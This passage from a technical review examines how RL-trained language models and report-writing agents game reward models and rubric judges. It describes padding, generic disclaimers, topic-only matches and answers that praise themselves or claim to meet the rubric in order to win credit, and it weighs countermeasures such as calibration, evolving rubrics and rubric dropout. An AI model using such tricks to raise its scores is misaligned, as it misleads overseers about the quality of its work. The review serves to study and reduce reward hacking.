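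| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The four strongest reward models (all but the older DeBERTa model) had negative correlations with answer length after calibration. Allen's correlation was already negative before calibration, while the three Skywork models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

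On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was in the opposite direction. All five correlations ended positive, and those for the four strongest models ended further from zero than they began. This may be because harder problems produce longer answers with lower rewards. The pooled trend would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would favour longer answers. Average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, mostly because Allen's fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

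These effects on quality are modest, and calibration did help some models. Lamparth and colleagues also used the same calibration strength for every reward model instead of tuning it for each. Lamparth and Fein helped develop mechanistic reward shaping too, so its better results here don't come from an independent test. The numerical mismatch is harder to dismiss, because a developer who checked only the pooled correlation would have thought the length bias was almost gone.

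Rubric scores could make the problem worse for reports, because some questions have easier rubrics than others and broad questions attract longer reports. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring the correlation within prompts, and they define a version of the linear correction that ignores any constant added to all the rewards for one prompt. That would correct for differences in rubric difficulty, but it would still treat the relationship between length and quality within a question as bias, even where the longer reports contain more findings.

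### Overcorrection towards short answers

Some reward models have the opposite bias, toward concise answers. Fein and colleagues paired correct answers to math problems with wrong ones and checked how often each reward model chose the correct answer. A model without a length bias should do equally well whether the correct answer is concise or wordy. DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove length bias, did worse in that case and could score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. A reward with this flaw could teach a report-writing agent to leave out evidence that a correct report needs.

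The direction of the bias can depend on the type of text. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that overcorrected in mathematics, favoured longer answers to AlpacaEval prompts, with a within-prompt correlation of +0.134. Fein and colleagues therefore built a separate wordiness direction for AlpacaEval instead of reusing the one from mathematics. Developers of report-writing agents would probably need to build a direction from reports, for example by having a language model pad a report without adding findings.

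Where the correction fit the bias, it closed the gap between concise and wordy answers both for DeBERTa, which had favoured wordiness, and for newer models that had penalized it. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Overall accuracy can hide a large trade between types of error. Shinoda and colleagues tested calibration on RM-Bench, which separates pairs in which the better answer has the more elaborate style from pairs in which the worse one does. Elaborate style here includes length and formatting. Zhao and colleagues made a similar split by length alone. In both tests, overall accuracy barely changed:

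| Correction | Reward model | Longer or more elaborate answer is better | Shorter or plainer answer is better | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | FsfairX | 88.4% → 59.6% | 49.8% → 80.1% | 71.3% → 71.3% |
| Calibration | GRM | 86.7% → 69.5% | 45.7% → 67.0% | 68.0% → 68.9% |
| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% | 70.1% → 69.8% |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma2-9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% | 66.4% → 67.3% |

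Calibration reversed FsfairX's bias. Its error rate when the more elaborate answer was better rose from about 12% to about 40%. GRM and the two FiMi-RM models ended up much closer to balance.

Zhao and colleagues argue that lower accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better does not mean a less capable reward model, since a model that ranked purely by length would get every one of those pairs right. This is a fair point about where the original accuracy came from, but the corrected model still rejects some longer answers that are better. How much that matters depends on how common it is for the longer answer to be better. This was true of 58% of Zhao and colleagues' test pairs, and it could be more common among reports on broad questions, where longer ones often contain more findings.

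The effect of calibration also depends on the benchmark. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, the same calibration raised FsfairX's overall accuracy from 86.7% to 90.1%. Accuracy fell by less than two points on pairs where the longer answer was better and rose by eight points on pairs where the shorter one was.

According to Fein and colleagues, Bu and colleagues observed in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025) that methods for separating length from quality often overcorrect and perform poorly later on. Bu and colleagues' method adjusts the reward to the prompt. For reports, that could mean correcting less for length on a broad question than on a narrow one, although the developer would need a reliable way to tell broad questions from narrow ones.

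Lamparth and colleagues distinguish two causes of overcorrection. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker one would improve the answers, or length may carry real information about quality, in which case no strength of correction would help. They recommend trying several strengths and publishing how quality changes. They did not do this when they re-evaluated calibration, so either cause could explain the losses they found.

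Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler correction, which finds the neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks or words copied from the prompt, and replaces that activity with its median value. The method changes fewer than 2% of a reward model's neurons. It largely avoids the trade-off, but partly because it has so little effect. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 88.4% to 89.0% when the more elaborate answer was better, and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% when it was worse.

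### Dividing the training loss by length

Even with a reward that ignores length, the training algorithm can favour long or short reports through the way it averages over tokens. Standard GRPO uses per-response averaging. It averages over the tokens of each report, and then over the reports in the group:

weight per token = advantage ÷ (tokens in the report × reports in the group)

Token-level averaging pools all the tokens instead:

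weight per token = advantage ÷ total tokens in the group

The table compares them for four reports, two with rewards of 0.7 and two with rewards of 0.5. The weights are in millionths.

| Report | Tokens | Advantage | Per-response averaging | Token-level averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, short | 1,000 | +1 | +250 | +100 |
| Good, long | 4,000 | +1 | +62.5 | +100 |
| Poor, short | 1,000 | −1 | −250 | −100 |
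| Poor, long | 4,000 | −1 | −62.5 | −100 |

Per-response averaging divides the training signal by the length of the response. If one of two equally poor reports is four times as long as the other, training discourages each of its tokens only a quarter as strongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this teaches a model to make its wrong answers longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

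Liu and colleagues' fix, Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may write, so that length no longer affects the weight. It also drops the division by the group's standard deviation. They derive how training should change a model to increase its expected reward, and the result includes no division by length or standard deviation.

They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward gains slowed, whereas Dr. GRPO restrained the growth and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

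Other researchers disagree about the size of the effect. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) makes the same argument and finds that training on both correct and incorrect answers produces longer outputs than training on correct answers alone. In *R²PO* (2026), GRPO lengthened wrong answers by 5% compared with an early stage of training, from 281 tokens to 295, and left correct ones at 212. The measurement covered only 100 problems.

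*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the length bias minor in GRPO, because the contributions from good and bad answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that computes one probability ratio per answer instead of one per token. Good answers dominate GSPO's updates, so dividing by answer length makes outputs shorter.

Token-level averaging does not guarantee a stable length either. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes training a trillion-parameter reasoning model, reports that answers kept growing under a token-level loss. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length, with only a marginal gain in reward. The paper attributes the growth to the loss giving long answers more total influence. In the example above, a 4,000-token report has four times the influence of a 1,000-token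 one. This explanation is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' derivation, in which equal weight per token introduces no bias. Both studies observed answers growing longer, but the cause remains unsettled.

A developer may be using per-response averaging without having chosen it. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that GRPO builds on. All five divided the loss by answer length, even though the published formula does not.

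Changing the divisor in the loss won't fix a judge that rewards padding. If padding lifts a long report's score above the group average, per-response averaging weakens the reinforcement on each token because the report has so many. Token-level averaging removes that weakening, so switching to it while the judge still rewards padding could make the agent learn padding faster.

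## Rubric grading and why it can reward padding

Another way to discourage padding is to grade with a rubric, so that the judge has to decide item by item whether the report contains what the question requires. When the judge gives only one overall grade, length can influence it without anyone noticing.

### The rubric score

Rubric items are either presence criteria, which reward a report for containing something, such as the results of the main trials, or absence criteria, which reward it for avoiding something, such as repetition or a false statement.

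Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the score like this:

score = (weight of desired items met + weight of undesired items avoided) ÷ total weight of all items

The formula here counts every weight as positive, while DR Tulu's subtracts points when a report has a fault. Under DR Tulu's formula, the vitamin D report would score 0.67 with repetition and 0.83 without it, instead of 0.6 and 0.8. The choice of formula doesn't affect GRPO, because on any one question one score is a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant, and both the multiple and the constant cancel out when GRPO calculates the advantages.

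A developer can also let the judge decide how to combine the rubric items. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Rubrics as Rewards*, giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This worked slightly better than a fixed weighted sum, but a single rating doesn't show which items earned the reward.

### Why itemized criteria looked harder to game

Gunjal and colleagues turned to rubrics partly because reward models fitted to human preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting. These features have less influence on a judge that has to decide whether an answer gives the right dose. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) recommends objective items that each cover a single aspect of quality, which makes them easier to check. Its rationale is that crediting a bad answer often does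 more damage in reinforcement learning than failing to credit a good one.

Early results from rubric grading were encouraging. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical questions without searching, then tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on one overall grade, 31.7% when the judge had a reference answer to compare against, and 35.9% when the judge used question-specific rubrics. HealthBench also uses rubrics, so some of that gain may be skill at satisfying rubrics. Models trained on science rubrics also did better on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test where padding doesn't help, though the relative improvement over training on an overall grade was at most 7%.

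There is also evidence that rubric judges don't reward length itself. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges graded six sets of answers to the same questions. Within a question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a median rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74 depending on the judge. But the three sets with answers of about 520 characters scored almost the same on average as the three with answers of about 230 characters (0.875 and 0.868). The paper concludes that the judges reward covering more criteria, which longer answers to the same question tend to do. However, the answers were all very short, and the comparison involved no training against the rubric.

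If a rubric rewards coverage, empty filler doesn't raise the score, but text that touches on one more criterion does. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, varied how much detail they asked two chat models to give on Chinese clinical questions. Scores rose by 0.058 per 1,000 characters. Asking for detailed instead of concise answers lengthened the median answer by about 1,400 characters for one model and 1,700 for the other, which corresponds to a gain of 0.08 to 0.10 at that rate. The instruction changed the content as well as the length, so part of the increase may reflect better answers.

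In the checklist study, an early form of gaming appeared during training, when the models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. An overview can mention every topic on a checklist without telling the reader much about any of them.

### A padded report against a tight one

Suppose a rubric has nine presence criteria and one conciseness criterion, all with equal weight.

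| Report | Presence criteria met | Conciseness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 7 of 9 | Failed | 0.7 |
| Tight | 5 of 9 | Met | 0.6 |

The padded report scores higher, and training will reinforce it. If the two extra criteria it meets call for the results of two large trials, it probably deserves the higher score. But it would get the same credit for a stock sentence telling the reader to consult a doctor and a paragraph that names a guideline without using it.

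If conciseness had a weight of 2, both reports would score 7/11. Any higher weight would put the tight report ahead, but only until the policy learned to satisfy another easy criterion.

A yes-or-no conciseness criterion also lowers a report's score only once, whereas a length penalty lowers it for every extra token. A report that fails on conciseness but meets all nine presence criteria scores 0.9, however long it is. If every report in a GRPO group fails on conciseness, the criterion doesn't affect their relative scores, and training responds only to the presence criteria.

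### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied how much of a rising rubric score reflects better answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. The model wrote single answers of up to 2,000 tokens without searching. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics.

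For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers against the same rubrics but was not used in training. The questions, answers and rubrics are the same, so any gap between the training score and the panel's score comes from the judges.

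To track errors that training exploits, the researchers compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and looked at criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They define:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all new credits

If the judge starts crediting three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and all three panel models reject the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. If only two reject it, the rate is zero. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their figures as lower bounds.

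| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39% → 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63% → 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |
| Growth in answer length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in answer length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

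A judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria can still be too unreliable for training, because training reinforces any answer that earns credit, including those credited by mistake. By the end of training, most of what the weak judge newly credited in medicine was wrong according to all three panel models. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

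Part of the rise could come from how the rate is calculated. A criterion that loses its credit and later regains it counts as new again, so once real improvement slows, random changes in the judge's marks make up more of the total. That can't explain why the answers stopped improving. The panel's score for the weak-judge medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36. On HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as the grader, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and fell back to 0.277, while the strong-judge policy ended at 0.316. Training with the weak judge improved the model at first, but it continued long after the gains had stopped.

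The panel is also made up of language models. Its members were tested against pass-or-fail marks from medical and science experts. They scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. Those scores are within the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks. The strong training judge also scored about 80, so it may be nearly as good a grader as the panel checking it. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The experts marked answers from older GPT-4 models, so their marks don't show how well the panel grades text from a policy that has learned to score well with a judge.

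### Three ways a judge gives too much credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the cause of each of the 53,447 cases in which a criterion was wrongly credited, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share of cases | What the rubric requires | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial match on a compound criterion | 36.0% | The effect on hip fractures and on spine fractures | Only the effect on hip fractures |
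| Implicit content taken as explicit | 34.6% | A statement that the results may not apply to frail patients | The average age of the participants |
| Topical match | 29.4% | The effect of vitamin D on fractures | A paragraph on vitamin D and bone density |

All three errors let the policy earn credit for a sentence on the right topic, even if the sentence lacks the specific finding that the rubric's author had in mind. This may be one reason why answers grew more under the weak judge.

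The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from rubric checking in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. However, the same model described every case, which could make the two judges look more alike than they are. If the errors are shared, adding a second judge of the same kind would remove few of them.

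Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted flaws in a reward to study how quickly a policy finds them. The reward was an ordinary rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had some irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a small Qwen model in eight such set-ups, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six.

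The policy found a flaw in the judge sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature that the flaw rewarded. In the instruction-following runs, the odds of the favoured words appearing were slightly higher in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones (odds ratio 1.09), and exploitation began at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones (0.53), and exploitation began at step 478. Six runs are too few to establish a general rule, and none of the planted flaws rewarded length. But longer answers tend to cover more of a rubric, so if the pattern holds, a policy should discover a judge's bias toward length early.

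### Deciding when to stop training

The weak judge's score rises almost to the last step, so it doesn't indicate when training should end. Calling three frontier models for every criterion at every checkpoint would be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which doesn't require a judge.

At each checkpoint, they show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculate how probable those answers are under the same policy with the rubric in view and without it:

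gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. If the gap stops closing or widens again, the policy has stopped learning the rubric's requirements.

The method requires the answers written with the rubric in view to be a good target, and in these tests they were. In the weak-judge medical run, the panel scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout, while the policy's ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38. Across all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 training steps of each other.

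Stopping training at the right point improved the panel's score only slightly. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping when the training judge's score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

### Where a strong judge still favours worse answers

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves out something important. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical policy trained with the strong judge and compared its final answers with those of the untrained model on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair twice, once with the rubric and once without it.

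Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Majority voting produced a clear winner under both methods on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the judges chose the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
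|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Using a stronger judge reduced the drop in quality but did not eliminate it. In GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell 1.65 and 0.31 points. The science policy trained with the strong judge was the best of the four, but it won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

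The self-internalization gap did not reveal this. It kept narrowing until the end of both strong-judge runs because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, not qualities the rubric leaves out.

However, the judges without a rubric were told to rate conciseness and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions closely match the trained model's weakness, so the 78.4% might have been lower with plainer instructions. The wording is less likely to explain the drop in factual correctness, since a separate count of the claims in the answers also found more false ones as training went on.

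The effect was also milder on HealthBench prompts, where the same trained model's conciseness fell by 1.38 points and its overall rating by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on absence criteria. But the model never trained on those rubrics, and these ratings didn't use them. The questions themselves seem a likelier reason, since answers to them grew 1.7 times longer, while answers to the original test questions nearly tripled.

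### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics required too much content and penalized too little of it. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for the 500 questions. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can hardly list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or off topic.

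The last column of this table shows how much each type contributed to the higher score. This is the type's share of the weight multiplied by the change in how often answers met it.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Points added to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific assertion | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +6.2 |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +3.2 |
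| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.6 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +2.9 |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.8 |
| Constraint (something to avoid) | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.1 |

Nearly half of the gain from training came from specific assertions, rubric criteria that require the answer to state a particular fact, so the model learned more than padding. But the two types of criteria with the largest increases, disclaimers and topic mentions, are among the easiest to satisfy. Disclaimers held 8.4% of the weight but supplied about a fifth of the gain, and one sentence advising the reader to see a doctor may be enough to earn the credit.

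The answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. For each question, the researchers compared how rubric satisfaction, length and factual claims changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Meeting presence criteria correlated with length (0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but its correlation with the share of claims that were false was close to zero. Answers that met more presence criteria therefore contained more errors mainly because they contained more claims. Absence criteria showed no relationship with length.

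Pooling all the questions would have hidden this pattern, because hard questions lead to both low rubric scores and many false claims. But even within a question, any two quantities that both rise during training will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. Mahmoud and colleagues present the rubrics' imbalance as a plausible explanation, not a proven cause.

### Length as a symptom

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that changing the rubric's weights did not keep answers from becoming less appropriate. On a separate appropriateness score for medical questions, the model scored 54.1 before training and 25.3 after training on a reweighted rubric. Making the answers 42% shorter did not change appropriateness. A stronger penalty for diverging from the starting model restored it, but only by preventing the policy from learning much.

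The study also fine-tuned the model on example answers released with the RubricHub rubrics, without any rubric reward, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. It concludes that the data are sound and that the damage comes from adding up the criteria. Under a summed score, meeting one more criterion always raises the total, however badly the added material fits the rest of the answer. This would explain why cutting length alone achieved so little, since a shorter answer can still be a string of loosely connected items. The finding concerns only one way of reweighting, so a different balance of presence and absence criteria might still work better.

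An experiment by Gunjal and colleagues also suggests that absence criteria don't easily solve the problem. Removing the pitfall items from their automatically generated rubrics left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. They suspect that a language model struggles to anticipate the mistakes that matter, so the pitfalls it writes are too generic to penalize much. But Mahmoud and colleagues found that presence criteria hold 76.1% of the weight on HealthBench, so the score would barely change if answers became bloated. Some developers instead rewrite the rubric during training as new forms of gaming appear.

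### How far this carries over to reports

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each set-up only once, so they can't say how much the figures would vary between runs. Their policies also wrote from memory, whereas a report-writing agent can look facts up. This could help it avoid some false claims, but it also makes presence criteria easier to satisfy, because the agent can add a sentence or two from every page it retrieves.

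The closest evidence from real report-writing agents comes from *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which graded commercial products against criteria written by experts. Even the leading agents, from Google and OpenAI, met less than 68% of the criteria on average. Each of the benchmark's 101 questions has 20 to 43 criteria, which leaves plenty that an agent could still meet by adding text.

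In *ResearchRubrics*, longer reports scored somewhat higher. The correlation between length and score was about 0.20 to 0.28 for Google's and OpenAI's agents, whose reports averaged about 7,500 and 6,300 words. It was weaker for Perplexity's agent, which averaged 1,800 words and met only about half of the criteria. Sharma and colleagues think that longer reports do better mainly because they cover more criteria, and that part of the extra length is real information.

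A correlation of 0.28 means that length accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores, far less than in some chat reward models, where Singhal and colleagues found that length dominated. The correlation also pools different questions, so it can't show whether padding a particular report would raise its score. And it was measured on finished products, whereas in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments the answers grew longer as training pushed the rubric score up.

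## Changing the rubric and the judge to resist gaming

A fixed rubric doesn't penalize a trick its writer didn't foresee, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that a stronger judge doesn't solve this problem. Researchers have therefore tried changing the rubric during training, or changing what the judge accepts as proof that a report meets a criterion. Some of these changes work only after somebody has noticed the trick, while others can act against gaming that nobody has described.

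### How DR Tulu rewrites its rubric

The developers of DR Tulu, the report-writing agent, let a language model add criteria while the agent trains. Shao and colleagues describe the procedure for each question:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for the question. GPT-4.1 reads the results and writes a first set of criteria, which stays in force throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent writes several reports. GPT-4.1 reads them side by side, along with their search results and the current rubric, and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward a strength or a newly found fact, and negative ones penalize a fault.
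3. The judge scores every report on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the agent.
4. The program calculates the standard deviation of the marks on each added criterion. It deletes any criterion on which all the reports got the same mark, then keeps a fixed number of those with the highest spread. The first set of criteria is exempt.

For example, if only one report on vitamin D includes a recent trial, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion for including that trial. It can also penalize a report that copies its sources word for word to raise its citation score.

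Searching before writing the criteria makes them more specific. Shao and colleagues distinguish criteria that state what a report should contain, such as the names of two benchmarks, from vaguer ones that only require it to discuss benchmarks. A report can satisfy the vaguer criteria by touching on the topic or even by inventing facts. Only 22% of the criteria a model wrote from memory were specific, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training.

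To compare kinds of fixed rubrics, the researchers trained an early version of the agent for 500 steps with each. The table shows the resulting scores on four benchmarks for long answers and reports.

| Rubric used in training | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
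| Written from memory | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The search-based rubric did best on average, but nearly all the improvement came from ScholarQA, a test of scientific literature reviews that also grades citations. On the other three benchmarks, the largest gain was 0.4 points. These runs used only scientific questions, which may explain part of the difference.

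Adding criteria during training helped further. In a longer comparison, the model trained without the evolving criteria scored up to 2 points lower on the average of three benchmarks, and the gap widened as training continued. This is a modest part of the overall gain from reinforcement learning, as the full training run raised the four-benchmark average from 53.9 to 65.6. The comparison measured benchmark scores, not gaming, so the 2 points may come as much from new facts in the rubric as from penalties for gaming.

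A small test shows more directly how a new criterion can reduce a fault that nobody predicted. Shao and colleagues trained a model without search tools on a single request, for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that supplies a language model with retrieved text. The initial rubric asked only that the survey mention the first paper on the technique. Some drafts contained Python code. After the evolving rubric gained a penalty for irrelevant code, such drafts became less common. However, the test covered only one request and started from a deliberately thin rubric.

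Evolving rubrics don't make the training reward a reliable measure of quality. Shao and colleagues found that models with the highest training reward did not always score highest on the benchmarks. A model that skipped the first stage of training, in which DR Tulu imitated good research sessions, earned more reward during reinforcement learning but did far worse on the benchmarks. Shao and colleagues suspect that the training judge's preferences differ from those of the benchmark judges, and that when all of a weak model's reports are poor, the judge may choose between them based on superficial features. Within a single run, higher reward usually did go with better benchmark scores, so the problem mainly affects comparisons between runs.

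### When every report has the same fault

DR Tulu's method learns from differences between reports. Suppose the agent writes eight reports on vitamin D and all of them open with a page of general background. GPT-4.1 might write a negative criterion for this, but the penalty would lower every score equally, so GRPO would get no signal to cut the background. The program would then delete the criterion because all eight reports got the same mark.

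GPT-4.1 may never write the criterion, because it is instructed to leave out anything that applies equally to all the reports. Putting the criterion in the permanent first set would prevent its deletion, but it still wouldn't affect training until it applied differently to one of the reports. If one of the eight later drops the background, GPT-4.1 can write the criterion again, and that report will benefit.

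Even then, the program may delete the criterion if there are too many to keep, because it ranks criteria by the standard deviation of their marks. A fault found in seven reports out of eight gives a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a fault found in four, so a nearly universal fault ranks below one that splits the group evenly. The ranking also can't separate real differences in quality from a judge's inconsistent marking, since both raise the standard deviation.

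Evolving rubrics can counter gaming that the developers did not foresee, but only while some reports avoid it. They therefore work better against a trick that is just appearing than against padding that the agent already adds to every report.

### Scoring on a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change the rubric without writing any new criteria. At each training step, their program ignores a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the score from the rest:

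score = weight of kept criteria that the answer meets ÷ total weight of kept criteria

The program uses the same selection for all answers to a question, because otherwise GRPO could not compare them fairly. It draws a new selection at the next step.

The idea behind dropout is that a criterion rewarded at every step gives the policy a stable target. Many rubrics repeat generic criteria, such as "well-organized", across questions. A policy can learn to earn this credit by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the rest of the answer contains, and dropout makes the credit less dependable.

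Yang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 models that write single answers. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to questions from separate benchmarks. Claude Sonnet is a stronger judge and costs about 20 times as much. The table gives Claude Sonnet's scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

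| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, peak | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, peak | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On ResearchQA, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the rubric. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, well above the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when the developer can't tell when the score has peaked.

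The reason dropout works is less clear. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout changes only the scale of the expected advantage. It mainly adds noise, especially for answers whose lead depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

In the earlier example, the padded report met seven of nine presence criteria and failed on conciseness, while the tight one met five and passed. Assuming the padded report meets every presence criterion the tight one does, plus two more, keeping five of the ten criteria at random would put the padded report ahead in 50% of selections and the tight one ahead in 14%, with ties in the rest. Training would still favour padding on average, because the extra text earns credit on more than one criterion.

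Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout in a similar way. If three criteria cover much the same requirement and the program drops each independently with 50% probability, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a block, which removes the shared requirement 50% of the time. This raised the stronger judge's scores further at the same dropout rate.

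Their results also raise a doubt about DR Tulu's preference for criteria with a high spread. They compared dropout with POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which answers in a group differ most, and POW3R scored worse than ordinary training. That test used single-answer models and a fixed set of criteria, so it doesn't show that DR Tulu's selection does harm. They also found that answers became similar and template-like late in ordinary training, whereas dropout preserved more variety. If report-writing agents behave the same way, an evolving rubric would have fewer differences to draw on as training goes on, and dropout might help.

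Dropout can weaken gaming that nobody foresaw, because it doesn't require anyone to identify the trick first. But it can't remove a particular trick, because the criterion that rewards the trick keeps returning to the rubric.

### Making the judge quote its evidence

A judge may give an answer credit just for claiming to meet a criterion. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, found an extreme case in chat models trained on science questions. The policy first learned to imitate answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, and was then trained by reinforcement learning with Qwen3-32B as the judge. After 600 steps, 75.2% of its answers mentioned the rubric or praised their own correctness, structure or length. One answer to a physics problem claimed to give the full derivation, be at least 7,000 words long and meet the rubric. The judge gave it full marks for a derivation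 it did not provide.

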